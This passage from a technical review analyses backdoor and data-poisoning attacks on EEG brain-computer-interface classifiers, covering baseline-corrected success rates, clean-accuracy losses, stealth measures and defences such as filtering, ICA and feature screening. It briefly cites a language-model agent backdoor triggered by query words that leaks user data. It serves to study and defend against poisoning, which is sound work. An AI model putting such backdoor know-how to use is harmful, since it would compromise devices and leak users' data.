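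Studies of other kinds of data make the same comparison. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) uses synthetic speech as the trigger. The trigger barely changed the clean model's decisions, while the poisoned model classified almost no triggered recordings correctly. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) attacks models that predict where people look when searching a scene. In one attack, the trigger lowered the clean model's performance by only 0.2%, while the attack succeeded more than half the time at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

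### Correcting for the baseline

In Meng and colleagues' preprint, the trigger alone had a much larger effect. On the error-related data, at the highest of the three pulse amplitudes, a clean DeepCNN assigned 28.26% of the scored trials to the target class, and a clean EEGNet assigned 8.87%. After poisoning, the rates rose to 98.70% for DeepCNN and 90.83% for EEGNet.

Subtracting the baseline gives a gain of 70 points for DeepCNN and 82 for EEGNet, which makes the attack on DeepCNN look weaker. But DeepCNN had less room to gain, because more than a quarter of its trials received the target class without any poisoning. Dividing by the available room solves this. With $s$ for the attack success rate and $b$ for the clean model's rate on the same triggered trials,

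$$\text{corrected rate}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

The corrected rates are 98.2% for DeepCNN and 89.9% for EEGNet, so DeepCNN was the more vulnerable network after all. These figures are calculated from the preprint's published percentages and don't appear in the preprint itself. Toxicologists use the same formula in insecticide trials to correct for insects that would have died without the insecticide.

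The formula assumes that the poisoned model assigns the target class to every trial that the clean model already assigns to it. Under that assumption, it gives the share of the remaining trials that changed class because of the poisoning. When $b$ is close to 1, few trials remain, so a small measurement error has a large effect on the result.

The baseline is also a realistic goal for a defence. Removing the backdoor from the DeepCNN above should lower the success rate to about 28%, not to zero. Jiang and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning, which by this standard effectively removed the backdoor from ShallowCNN when the poison was chosen at random, because the average success rate fell to about that of a network trained without poison.

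### Which trials researchers score

In the 2023 version of their paper, Meng and colleagues again score only "true non-target trials". This convention is still common. For example, the image study *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds its trigger only to non-target test samples.

The researchers seem to have applied a further restriction, because the preprint reports a baseline of about 2% for a model with an accuracy of about 63%. All the preprint's tasks have two classes, so a misclassified non-target trial always receives the target class. If errors are equally common in both classes, about 37% of non-target trials should receive it without a trigger. A rate of 2% would then mean that the pulse had corrected nearly all of the model's mistakes on those trials.

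A strongly biased model could also produce these figures. If it classified 98% of non-target trials correctly but only 28% of target trials, its average accuracy would be 63%. A bias this strong could occur for one test person, but it is unlikely as an average over dozens of runs with balanced training classes.

More likely, Meng and colleagues excluded trials the model had already misclassified and counted how many of the rest changed class. They don't say so in either version of their paper, but Jiang and colleagues, whose paper has several of the same authors, scored their attacks this way. If both groups did, their percentages are more comparable than their written definitions suggest, although the experiments differ in other ways.

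The choice matters to anyone who wants to know how a device would behave. Take the earlier error-detection example, in which EEGNet had an accuracy of 0.655 and gave the target class to 5.2% of triggered trials before poisoning and 76.8% after it. Suppose that errors are equally common in both classes and that the trigger doesn't correct any of them. The rates over all non-target trials would then be roughly as follows:

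| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean EEGNet | 35% | 38% |
| Poisoned EEGNet | 35% | 85% |

The value of 85%, for instance, is the 34.5% of trials that were wrong already plus 76.8% of the other 65.5%.

The corrected rate is 75.5% whichever way one counts. If a fraction $e$ of the trials is wrong from the start, including those trials changes $s$ to $e+(1-e)s$ and $b$ to $e+(1-e)b$. The factor $1-e$ then cancels:

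$$\frac{(1-e)(s-b)}{(1-e)(1-b)}=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

Correction therefore makes studies that include misclassified trials comparable with studies that exclude them, as long as the clean and poisoned models make about the same number of ordinary errors.

### The floor in a multi-target attack

Liu and colleagues use a different score for Professor X, their attack with a separate trigger for each class. They insert each class's trigger in turn into every test trial, including the trigger for the trial's true class, and count how often the model outputs the trigger's class.

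With this method, a trigger that does nothing still has a success rate above zero. Suppose there are $c$ classes and none of the triggers affects the model. The model then gives the same answer $f(x)$ all $c$ times, and that answer matches exactly one of the classes:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)=c_i\big]=\frac{1}{c}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The result holds for every trial, so the floor is 33.3% for three classes and 25% for four, however accurate the model is.

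Using this floor as $b$ changes some of the results considerably. On the three-class emotion data, Professor X's success rate against EEGNet falls from 0.857 to 0.786. The success rate of the comparison attack that fills the start of a trial with a constant value falls from 0.382 to 0.073. The next table applies the same arithmetic to all the EEGNet results, rounded to whole percentages.

| Attack | SEED (%) | BCIC-IV-2a (%) | CHB-MIT (%) |
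|---|---|---|---|
| Professor X | 79 | 100 | 93 |
| Professor X with a random mask | 66 | 81 | 63 |
| Pulses of different heights | 67 | 77 | 75 |
| Shrinking the signal | 8 | 82 | 40 |
| Constant value at the start | 7 | 77 | 40 |
| Optimised spatial filters | 0 | −1 | 0 |

A value near zero means the triggers had no measurable effect, and chance can push it slightly below zero. The correction never changes the order of the attacks within a dataset, because they all have the same floor. But it does show that attacks with raw success rates of 38% were close to useless on the emotion data.

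The floor applies only to the average over classes. For a single class, a trigger with no effect succeeds as often as the model already predicts that class. The constant-value attack had success rates of 57.7%, 23.2% and 33.7% for the three emotions. These add up to 114.6%, only 14.6 points more than triggers with no effect would give. Much of the 57.7% may therefore reflect how often the model predicts that emotion anyway, rather than an effect of the trigger. For the spatial filters, the rates add up to 100.2%.

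Including the true class also raises the floor above what it would be under Meng and colleagues' rule. The clean EEGNet classified 47.7% of the emotion trials correctly, so a trigger with no effect would succeed 47.7% of the time when its target was the trial's true class. For the other two classes, the average would be half of the remaining 52.3%, or about 26%. Dropping the true-class cases would therefore lower the floor from 33% to 26%.

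#### The missing measurement

The floor is the right baseline only if the triggers have no effect on a clean model. Liu and colleagues report a success rate without an attack of exactly 0.333 or 0.250 for all three networks on all three datasets. A clean model that reacted to the triggers would be unlikely to produce these values every time, so the values are probably the theoretical floor rather than measurements on triggered trials.

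This is a gap in Professor X because its trigger for "happy" contains frequency amplitudes from a real happy trial. If an unpoisoned emotion classifier relies on those frequencies, the trigger could shift its predictions towards "happy". The true baseline would then exceed 33%, and the corrected success rate would be lower than 79%.

This effect is unlikely to explain the result on the motor-imagery data. The clean EEGNet classified only 32.7% of genuine trials in that data correctly, so parts of a genuine trial's spectrum probably would not make a clean model output the intended class 100% of the time.

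### What a high baseline means

With the pulse added, a clean DeepCNN classified 28% of the trials as the target class. This may be because the pulse resembles a feature that the network learned to associate with good feedback, in which case the model processes the trigger like a natural signal. The pulse may instead distort the trial and mask the evidence for the other class.

In this task, a repeating pulse could distort the signal by obscuring the voltage dip that marks a speller's error. A trial without a visible dip looks like a good-feedback trial.

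The baseline alone can't show whether the trigger resembles the target class or only distorts the trials. Both effects should grow with the pulse's amplitude, and in a two-class task every error on a non-target trial counts as a move to the target class. A task with more classes is more informative, because a trigger that resembles one class should move trials mainly to that class, while distorted trials should spread over several classes or collect in whichever class the model tends to predict for unclear inputs.

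As a control, researchers could also test the clean model with the same number of pulses, equally high but irregularly timed. If these raised the target-class rate just as much, the trigger's rhythm would not be the cause. Researchers could also add the trigger to trials that already belong to the target class. This should make the model more confident about those trials if the trigger resembles the target class, and less confident if it distorts the signal.

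Whichever explanation is correct, a high baseline means interference alone can disrupt a clean device. Replacing a poisoned model would then remove the backdoor but leave the device sensitive to the same signal.

A low baseline means that a clean model rarely changes its answer when the trigger appears. This is a form of stealth during use, since a second, clean model running alongside would show no sign of interference. In the training data, though, a low baseline can make an attacker's false labels easier to detect, because a clean model would disagree with most of the labels on the poisoned trials. That disagreement would be hard to interpret in a task like error detection, where the clean model also disagrees with about a third of the unaltered labels.

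### False triggers

The false-trigger rate is how often the poisoned model assigns the target class to non-target trials that lack the trigger, including trials with natural artefacts. Meng and colleagues don't report it, and searches turned up no figure for any EEG backdoor.

Accidental activations of the backdoor can change clean accuracy, but the effect can be tiny. If 2% of all trials contained a heartbeat or a machine's pulse that always activated the backdoor, and the model were otherwise right 65.5% of the time in both classes, accuracy on non-target trials would fall by 1.3 points. Accuracy on target trials would rise by 0.7 points, because the backdoor would give some of them their correct class by accident. The average of the two would fall by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs.

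*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) shows how to report the rate. It describes a language-model backdoor that responds to particular words in a user's query, and tests each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every configuration. One-word triggers caused false activations on 0.8–1.2% of ordinary queries, depending on the model, and two-word triggers on 0.2–0.3%. Longer triggers also made the attack succeed more often.

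Even a rate of 1% could be conspicuous in a brain-computer interface. A device that classifies one non-target trial every second would produce about 36 false activations an hour at 1%, and three or four at 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of test trials. Most ordinary trials look nothing like the trigger, so they are an easy test. Near matches are a harder test, as in the DNA experiments of Koilakos and colleagues. They matter for EEG because models trained on one short-period pulse usually responded to other short-period pulses too. A backdoor might therefore ignore most blinks and muscle bursts but respond to a regular heartbeat or a nearby pump.

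A useful test would therefore group the trials by artefact and include regular interference. It would also run a clean model on the same trials, since a large blink can cause an error without a backdoor. The errors the poisoned model made beyond those of the clean model would be the ones due to false triggers.

### Other measures of stealth

The pre-existing target-class rate measures a trigger's effect on a model, while most claims about stealth concern the trigger's effect on the signal. A trigger can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

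#### Visual inspection

Meng et al. and Liu et al. both support their stealth claims with plots of trials before and after poisoning. These plots help readers understand the trigger, but the researchers chose the examples and knew which trace was which.

A blind test would be more convincing. EEG readers would mark the suspicious trials in a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. The share of clean trials they marked would serve as the baseline, because a reader who marks half of all trials indiscriminately would also catch about half of the poisoned ones.

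#### Waveform distance

The simplest numerical measure is the size of the change relative to the size of the trial:

$$d_{\text{wave}}=\frac{\lVert T(x)-x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

A pulse with an amplitude of 20% of the EEG's standard deviation, present for 10% of the trial, produces a mean squared change of $0.2^2\times0.1=0.004$, or 0.4%, of the EEG's variance. Halving the amplitude of the whole trial produces a change of 25%, although the trace keeps its shape. By this measure, halving the signal is far more visible. Yet Liu and colleagues class their signal-shrinking attack as stealthy, because it preserves the shape and frequency distribution, and their pulse attack as non-stealthy. Viewing software that automatically rescales each trace would hide the shrinking, which would support their classification of that attack.

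A small change to the EEG can still have a large effect on a clean model. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes its evasion filter as stealthy because it causes little distortion, but the filter can reduce a clean model's accuracy to chance. In a two-class task, the model would then get about half of all trials wrong, which anyone monitoring the device's output would notice even if the EEG looked normal.

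#### Spectral distance

Another measure compares the power $P$ of the two trials at each electrode and frequency. Over $K$ such entries, the log-spectral distance in decibels is

$$d_{\text{spec}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(10\log_{10}\frac{P_{T(x)}(k)}{P_x(k)}\right)^2}.$$

Halving the amplitude changes every entry by 6 decibels, but scaling both trials to the same total power first makes the distance zero. A pulse mainly changes the entries at its harmonics.

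Averaging over all entries favours triggers that change only a few of them. Professor X alters a tenth of the frequencies on half the electrodes, which is 5% of the entries. If each of these changed by 4 decibels, the overall distance would be 0.9 decibels. A reviewer would struggle to detect even the 4-decibel changes in a single trial, because the power of steady random noise at one frequency typically varies by 5 to 6 decibels from trial to trial.

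A small distance between a poisoned trial and its clean version also has limited practical meaning, because a defender never sees the clean version and can only compare suspicious trials with other people's EEG or the rest of the dataset.

#### Feature-space plots

Liu and colleagues also use t-SNE to support their argument that pulses make a trial unrealistic while Professor X does not. This method plots each trial as a point on a flat map and tries to keep similar trials close together.

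A two-dimensional map of the trials depends on the features and settings the researchers choose, and flattening many dimensions into two can hide a separation that a classifier would find easily. A successful backdoor guarantees some separation inside the poisoned model, because the model must represent a trial differently with and without the trigger to give two different answers. If triggered trials overlap with clean ones in its last layers, they should overlap mainly with trials of the target class. A plot meant to show how natural the trigger looks should use the raw signal or the features of a clean model.

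## What a backdoor costs in clean accuracy

Most studies of EEG backdoors report that poisoning hardly changes clean accuracy, and on average this is true. But a few results show much larger drops, and these help explain why accuracy falls.

### When the model can't detect the trigger

A weak trigger can lower clean accuracy more than a strong one. A falsely labelled trial does little harm to clean accuracy if the model can detect its trigger, but if the trigger is too weak to detect, the trial becomes label noise, meaning ordinary EEG with the wrong label.

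The clearest example is the P300 experiment in the 2020 preprint by Meng and colleagues, where a clean EEGNet had an accuracy of 0.667. With the pulse at the lowest of three amplitudes, the poisoned model's accuracy was only 0.563, and the attack succeeded on just 5.76% of the scored trials. At the middle amplitude, five times larger, accuracy was 0.664 and the attack success rate was 97.57%. In both cases, the number of poisoned trials was 10% of the number of clean training trials.

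The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for eight combinations of dataset and model in that preprint. The attack success rate is in brackets.

| Data | Model | Lowest amplitude | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | −10.4 (6%) | −0.3 (98%) | −0.3 (98%) |
| P300 | xDAWN, linear | −15.8 (96%) | −3.6 (99%) | −2.4 (99%) |
| Error-related | EEGNet | +1.2 (17%) | 0.0 (77%) | +0.5 (91%) |
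| Error-related | DeepCNN | −0.3 (65%) | −0.5 (95%) | −0.5 (99%) |
| Error-related | xDAWN, linear | +2.5 (50%) | +1.7 (87%) | +1.2 (96%) |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | −1.9 (14%) | −1.3 (56%) | −0.8 (87%) |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | −1.6 (35%) | −1.5 (88%) | −2.3 (81%) |
| Motor imagery | CSP, linear | −3.2 (4%) | −3.8 (20%) | −4.3 (38%) |

#### Why the P300 loss was so large

A ten-point drop in clean accuracy is large when only about one training trial in eleven is poisoned. Part of the drop comes from how the researchers calculated accuracy.

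Suppose the clean training set has $n$ trials in each of two classes. The attacker adds $m$ trials with a false label and $k$ that really belong to the target class. Let $p_1(x)$ be how common an EEG pattern $x$ is in the target class, and $p_0(x)$ how common it is in the other class. A model that can't detect the trigger should then choose the target class when

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}>\frac{n-m}{n+k}.$$

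Without poison, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1. In the P300 experiment, $n$ was about 2,900 and the attacker added about 580 trials. If these had the usual mix of classes, about 480 had a false label, and the threshold drops to 0.81. The model then assigns the target class even to some trials that look slightly more like the other class.

The backdoor makes the model better at recognising real targets and worse at recognising non-targets. Meng and colleagues balanced the classes for training but not for testing. The volunteers watched six flashing images, one of which was the target, so about five sixths of the test trials were non-targets, and the losses on these outweighed the gains on targets.

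The size of the effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that the evidence for the two classes follows two equal bell curves and that the clean model is right 66.7% of the time in each class. The lower threshold then reduces accuracy on non-targets to 57% and raises it on targets to 75%. Overall accuracy falls to about 60%, which accounts for more than half of the loss. The noise may also have made the P300 itself harder to learn.

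The error-related data provide a check on this explanation because the attacker's target class, "good feedback", is the majority there, at about 71% of the test data, judging by the trial counts. The same shift towards the target class that can lower accuracy should therefore raise it here, and at the lowest amplitude accuracy did rise, from 0.661 to 0.673 for EEGNet and from 0.651 to 0.676 for xDAWN.

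The 2023 journal version by Meng and colleagues uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. In the bell-curve example, this would fall only from 66.7% to 66.2%, because the gain in one class nearly cancels the loss in the other. The journal version also starts the P300 tests at the earlier version's middle amplitude, so it omits the case in which EEGNet lost ten points.

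### The linear model that learned the trigger and still lost accuracy

Undetected triggers alone don't explain the xDAWN classifier's loss of accuracy. On P300 data at the lowest amplitude, its accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.480, yet the attack succeeded 96.40% of the time. A clean xDAWN model assigned only 1.33% of the same triggered trials to the target class, so the poisoned model had clearly learned the trigger.

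The likely reason is that a linear model cannot use the trigger only when it is present. It adds up weighted features to get a score, $s(x)=w^\top x+b$, and chooses the target class when the score exceeds a threshold. Adding a trigger $p$ raises the score of every trial by the same amount, $w^\top p$. This amount must be large to push nearly all non-target trials over the threshold. If the trigger is five times weaker, the weights in its direction must be five times larger.

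Ordinary EEG also varies in that direction. Large weights turn this variation into noise in the scores of clean trials, which pushes accuracy on them towards chance. The loss in clean accuracy shrank from 15.8 to 3.6 to 2.4 points as the trigger grew stronger, which is consistent with this explanation. In these tests the pulse also began at the same point in every trial, so a linear model could learn it as a fixed template. A network can avoid much of the loss by using a non-linear detector, like the squared term in Seddik and Seddik's small model.

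This explanation is an inference from the algebra and would need a direct test. But the result alone shows that a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee good clean accuracy. Poisoning can lower clean accuracy through trials the model fails to separate and through the changes the model makes to separate them.

The CSP classifier differed again, losing more accuracy on motor imagery as the pulse grew stronger. Its accuracy fell from 0.544 without poison to 0.512, 0.504 and finally 0.501, which is about chance level. CSP uses signal power, and a larger pulse adds more of it, so the poison may have drawn the filters away from the brain rhythms.

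### More evidence from other triggers

In one test by Meng and colleagues, adding the pulse to fewer channels also weakened the attack. On P300 data, the success rate against DeepCNN was 98.65% with the pulse on all channels, and 90.83%, 72.57% and 57.31% with it on 30%, 20% and 10% of them. Over the same steps, clean accuracy fell from 0.746 to 0.743, 0.714 and 0.704.

The transfer-learning experiments of Jiang and colleagues allow an even better comparison, because they tested four waveforms on the same network and data at the same poisoning rate. The table shows the results for ShallowCNN on their first motor-imagery dataset, where the clean model had a balanced accuracy of 74.0%. Each cell gives balanced accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent.

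| Trigger | Trials chosen at random | Trials chosen by minimum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pulse | 71.1 / 5.0 | 67.9 / 14.5 |
| Sawtooth | 71.7 / 39.2 | 68.8 / 59.0 |
| Sine wave | 71.8 / 53.3 | 69.8 / 77.8 |
| Random pulse | 73.2 / 84.6 | 71.9 / 97.0 |

In both columns, accuracy fell least with the triggers that the network learned best. Some of the differences between triggers are tiny, but the whole range is two points in the first column and four in the second. Because Jiang and colleagues used balanced accuracy on balanced data, a change in the class mix can't explain the pattern.

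The second column is lower throughout. The minimum-uncertainty rule selects the clearest examples of their class, so mislabelling them does more damage if the network misses the trigger. With the narrow pulse, the rule raised the success rate by 9.5 points but more than doubled the loss of accuracy, from 2.9 to 6.1 points.

### Accuracy as the poisoning rate rises

Meng and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned trials from 1% to 10% of the number of clean training trials, and clean accuracy changed little. For EEGNet, 6% was enough for an average attack success rate of about 60% on the error-related and motor-imagery data, and 1% gave about 80% on P300 data. In the 2023 version, which used four classes of imagined movement instead of two and different trigger amplitudes, 60% success required a poisoning rate of 4%.

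In the preprint, 6% was only about 130 trials for the error-related data and 100 for motor imagery, and 1% of the P300 set was 58. At 1%, steady accuracy is weak evidence that the network has separated the poisoned trials from the rest, because by the same bell-curve calculation, 58 undetected poisoned trials would lower P300 accuracy by less than a point. At 10%, the expected loss is more than six points, so steady accuracy does suggest that the network has learned the trigger.

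Jiang and colleagues found similar curves when they poisoned 1–10% of all source trials. Balanced accuracy generally stayed close to that of the clean models, whether they chose the trials to poison at random or by any of the six selection rules. The attack success rate rose quickly for EEGNet and DeepCNN but was often low for ShallowCNN at small poisoning rates. Because they relabelled only non-target trials, poisoning 5% of a balanced set mislabels a tenth of the non-target class.

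However, their averages combine very different results across datasets. With 5% random poisoning, ShallowCNN's mean accuracy over the four datasets rose from 66.3% to 66.5%. Accuracy fell on three of them, by 0.9, 0.9 and 2.9 points, but rose by 5.6 points on the second motor-imagery dataset.

That gain is hard to explain. The clean ShallowCNN scored 65.9% on this dataset, while the poisoned versions scored between 70.0% and 73.8% across all triggers and selection rules. EEGNet and DeepCNN also improved, by about three points each with random poisoning. Since the poisoned ShallowCNN scores are so close together, the clean result may be the unusual one. The clean models may also have chosen "left hand" too often for new people, which the extra "right hand" labels corrected. Per-class accuracies would show which explanation is right.

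### Clean-label poisoning

Professor X, the attack by Liu and colleagues, mixes spectra from real trials and keeps the true labels, so label noise can't explain its effect on clean accuracy. Clean accuracy improved in some models, though the attack could lower it if a network came to rely on the planted frequencies and learned less about the natural signal.

| Data | EEGNet: clean → poisoned | DeepCNN: clean → poisoned | LSTM: clean → poisoned |
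|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (SEED) | 0.477 → 0.535 | 0.497 → 0.534 | 0.506 → 0.519 |
| Motor imagery (BCIC-IV-2a) | 0.327 → 0.323 | 0.301 → 0.315 | 0.264 → 0.264 |
| Seizure phase (CHB-MIT) | 0.508 → 0.477 | 0.443 → 0.469 | 0.462 → 0.444 |

The largest gain in clean accuracy was 5.8 points, for EEGNet on emotion data. The poisoned model also trained on data from one extra person, but this would enlarge the training set by only about 8%. The comparison attacks also used an extra person's data, and their clean accuracies on the same task ranged from 0.443 to 0.492. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, unless those attacks lost the benefit by distorting the EEG or its labels.

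Mixing a trial's amplitudes with those of another trial from the same class may itself have helped, because it resembles data augmentation and could make the network depend less on the signal strengths of particular people.

The search for electrodes and frequencies also rewarded clean accuracy, and it apparently used the test set. The search can explain only part of the gain, because Professor X still reached 0.520 with a random mask.

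A control model trained with the same extra person's trials, unaltered and correctly labelled, would separate these explanations. If its accuracy were also about 0.535, the extra data would explain the gain. If it were higher, the difference would be the accuracy lost to the poison, which the present comparison does not measure.

The smaller changes in the table are even less certain. For the poisoned EEGNet on seizure data, Liu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.477 in one table and 0.497 in another, with the same success rate of 0.944 in both. This two-point discrepancy is as large as many of the losses in clean accuracy that these studies are meant to measure.

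### Unchanged accuracy in a weak model

Stable accuracy means little if the clean model barely works. On four-class motor imagery, guessing would score 0.25 and the clean EEGNet scored 0.327, so an attack that destroyed everything the model had learned would lower its accuracy by only 7.7 points. Professor X left the LSTM's accuracy at 0.264 and succeeded 96.6% of the time, but the clean LSTM was just 1.4 points above guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

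It is more informative to compare the margins above guessing. If $a_c$ and $a_p$ are the accuracies of the clean and poisoned models and $g$ is the score from guessing, the share of the margin that remains is

$$\frac{a_p-g}{a_c-g}.$$

On this task, EEGNet retained 95% of its margin above chance under the Professor X attack. The pulse attack that Liu and colleagues used for comparison lowered accuracy from 0.327 to 0.270, leaving only 26% of the margin. In the two-class experiment, CSP retained about 2% at the highest amplitude.

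Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model works for individual users, because motor-imagery signals differ so much between people. If a poisoned model's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.25 for one of nine people and stayed the same for the others, the device would be useless to that person, but the average would drop by only 2.2 percentage points.

### How many trials does it take to notice a two-point drop?

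Suppose a supplier claims that a model has an accuracy of $p_0=0.65$, but a backdoor has reduced it to $p_1=0.63$. The buyer wants an 80% chance of noticing and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of test trials is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2\approx 3{,}550.$$

This treats the supplier's figure as exact. If it comes from a separate test of the same size, each test needs about 7,100 trials.

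Few buyers will have that many labelled trials. The next table gives the chance of noticing a two-point drop, at the same 5% risk of a false alarm, with as many trials as one test subject supplied in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. It uses clean accuracies close to those above.

| Task | Test trials from one person | Clean accuracy | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 340 | 0.65 | about 19% |
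| Four-class motor imagery | 576 | 0.327 | about 26% |
| P300 detection | about 3,300 | 0.667 | about 78% |

Even these chances are overestimates, because the formula assumes that the supplier's average applies to the buyer's test person. If clean accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the buyer would need about 155 people to detect a two-point drop in the average, no matter how many trials each person supplied.

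A matching clean model would make the comparison much easier because both models could classify the same trials. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the trials, about 1,550 trials would be enough. A hospital that buys a finished model rarely has a clean copy, but a developer who trains on downloaded data could train one model with the new data and one without.

#### Figures for each class and each person

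Developers should report accuracy for each class, because a poisoned model can improve on one and get worse on the other. In the P300 calculation, balanced accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but accuracy on non-targets fell from 66.7% to 57.2%. By the same formula, about 160 non-target trials would be enough to detect that fall.

This test mainly detects attacks that have partly failed. After EEGNet learned the stronger P300 trigger, it was only 0.3 points less accurate overall than the clean model. Meng and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, but it may have changed just as little.

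Papers should also report accuracy for each person, because a model can fail for a few people without much effect on the average. They should include the number of trials, so that readers can tell a real difference from chance, and a clean model's accuracy for the same person. A backdoor can go undetected even with these figures. In Jiang and colleagues' P300 results, accuracy on ordinary trials was around 0.6 for every person and differed little between the ways of choosing which trials to poison, but the attack success rate differed clearly from person to person.

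## Cleaning and screening the EEG data

Accuracy figures rarely expose a backdoor, so a developer who trains on other people's recordings has to examine those recordings. Routine EEG preprocessing might remove a trigger by accident. If it doesn't, the developer can search for the poisoned trials and discard them, or refuse data whose origin nobody can verify.

### Filtering and down-sampling

Frequency filters need little computation, and most EEG systems already use them. They remove a trigger only if its frequencies lie outside the band the developer keeps. Down-sampling has a similar limit, because a signal reduced to 150 samples per second loses only the frequencies above 75 Hz. Both steps leave most of the narrow period pulse intact.

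Liu and colleagues tested both steps against Professor X, which mixes the amplitudes of a real trial into chosen frequencies. They preprocessed the poisoned data and trained EEGNet on it. They repeated the tests with a version of the attack that had no reward for spacing the frequencies widely. One filter removed frequencies above 30 Hz. The other, labelled "20 Hz low", seems to have removed those below 20 Hz. It also lowered clean accuracy on motor imagery, which would fit, because motor imagery depends partly on rhythms at 8–12 Hz. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

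| Data | Reward for wide spacing | No preprocessing | Below 20 Hz removed | Above 30 Hz removed | Down-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Yes | 85.7 | 82.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Emotion | No | 85.9 | 81.6 | 33.3 | 80.7 |
| Motor imagery | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Motor imagery | No | 100.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 99.0 |
| Seizure phase | Yes | 94.4 | 91.4 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Seizure phase | No | 25.0 | 86.4 | 25.0 | 24.9 |

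Without the spacing reward, the 30 Hz filter reduced the success rate to its floor, which is 33.3% for the three-class emotion data and 25% for motor imagery. The search had apparently placed these triggers almost entirely above 30 Hz, so this filter alone disabled them.

With the reward, the same filter did not weaken the backdoor on either dataset. A one-second trial at 200 samples per second has frequency components 1 Hz apart, up to 100 Hz, and the attack alters about ten of them. If these were evenly spaced, roughly three would lie below 30 Hz, evidently enough for the network to learn the trigger. The filter also lowered clean accuracy on the emotion data from 0.535 to 0.463.

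The seizure results don't fit this pattern, and they are poor evidence for or against filtering. Without the spacing reward, the attack was at the floor before any filtering, yet it succeeded 86.4% of the time after the filter had removed the low frequencies. This may be because slow waves make up much of the power in seizure EEG, so removing them makes a weak high-frequency trigger a larger part of what remains. But the search selects for masks that work on unfiltered data, and even a random mask reached 72.1% on this dataset, so it is strange that this mask never worked without filtering. An accidental swap of the two numbers wouldn't explain the results either, because a filter that removes low frequencies would then have destroyed a trigger that probably consisted of high ones. The printed average for the full attack on this dataset is also wrong, at 92.0% when the three preprocessed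 results average 86.3%.

A developer who suspected a periodic pulse trigger could use a comb filter, which removes a narrow band around each harmonic. This requires knowing the pulse's period, and for a 0.2-second period it would also remove activity at 10 Hz, in the middle of a motor-imagery rhythm. No EEG study seems to have tried this. No filter can remove a trigger that enters the signal after filtering, for instance through a compromised software library. Repeating the filter immediately before classification would partly solve this problem.

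### Artefact removal

Developers use other methods for contamination that overlaps the brain signal in frequency. Several searches found no published test of these methods against an EEG trigger, so the last column of this table gives expectations based on how they work.

| Method | Needs | Removes | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Many channels, a fairly long recording and a rule for choosing what to delete | Sources with a fixed pattern across the scalp, such as blinks | Weak triggers, and those whose scalp pattern changes from trial to trial |
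| Artifact subspace reconstruction | A clean stretch of EEG from the same person and device | Short bursts much stronger than anything in the clean stretch | Triggers of ordinary strength, or triggers already present in the clean stretch |
| Amplitude rejection | A voltage limit, often around 100 microvolts | Every trial that exceeds the limit | Any trigger that stays below the limit |

Amplitude rejection is the least promising. If the EEG has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, the strongest pulse in Meng and colleagues' motor-imagery experiments would add only 30 microvolts. Rejection could even raise the poisoning rate. If it removes 200 of 1,000 clean trials because of large blinks but none of 100 poisoned trials, the ratio of poisoned to clean trials rises from 10% to 12.5%.

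ICA has a better chance against the pulse. It treats a recording $X$ as a mixture $X=AS$, where each row of $S$ is the activity of one source over time and the matching column of $A$ shows how strongly that source reaches each electrode. To delete source $k$, the developer subtracts its contribution:

$$X'=AS-a_k s_k.$$

A pulse that has the same scalp pattern in every trial behaves like a single source, so ICA might isolate it if it is strong enough. The developer would still have to delete it. The widely used program ICLabel sorts components into brain, eye, muscle, heart, mains hum, faulty channel and "other". A developer who deletes only the eye and muscle components could leave an isolated pulse in the data.

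The spatial-filter trigger, which remixes the channels with a matrix $W$, should survive ICA completely if the whole recording has passed through the filter. The recording is then $WAS$, and ICA finds the same sources with altered scalp patterns. Deleting one of them leaves

$$W(AS-a_k s_k),$$

which is cleaned EEG with the trigger still in it. If the attacker filtered only some of the trials, a single mixture no longer describes the recording, and the outcome is harder to predict.

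Developers may not clean their data with ICA. Kang, Chen and Wallraven (2026), in *I see artifacts*, found that ICA-based artefact removal did not improve the accuracy of deep networks on three brain-computer-interface tasks, so a developer who judges processing steps by their effect on accuracy would have little reason to include it.

Newer cleaning methods use neural networks trained to turn contaminated EEG into clean EEG. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a network's good overall score can hide leftover artefact or lost brain activity, and recommends comparing what the network removed with the known artefact. The same procedure would work for triggers if a researcher added a known trigger to clean trials, ran the cleaning method and measured how much of the removed signal was trigger and how much was EEG.

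Researchers also need to test whether cleaning makes a backdoor easier to plant, which might happen if it removes natural artefacts that resemble the trigger but leaves the trigger itself.

### Looking for poisoned trials in a network's features

Instead of changing the signals, a developer can train a network on the suspect data and look for trials that it represents in an unusual way. Spectral Signatures, a method from image research that Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger. For each class, the developer:

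1. records the features $h_i$ that a late layer of the network produces for each trial $i$ with that label;
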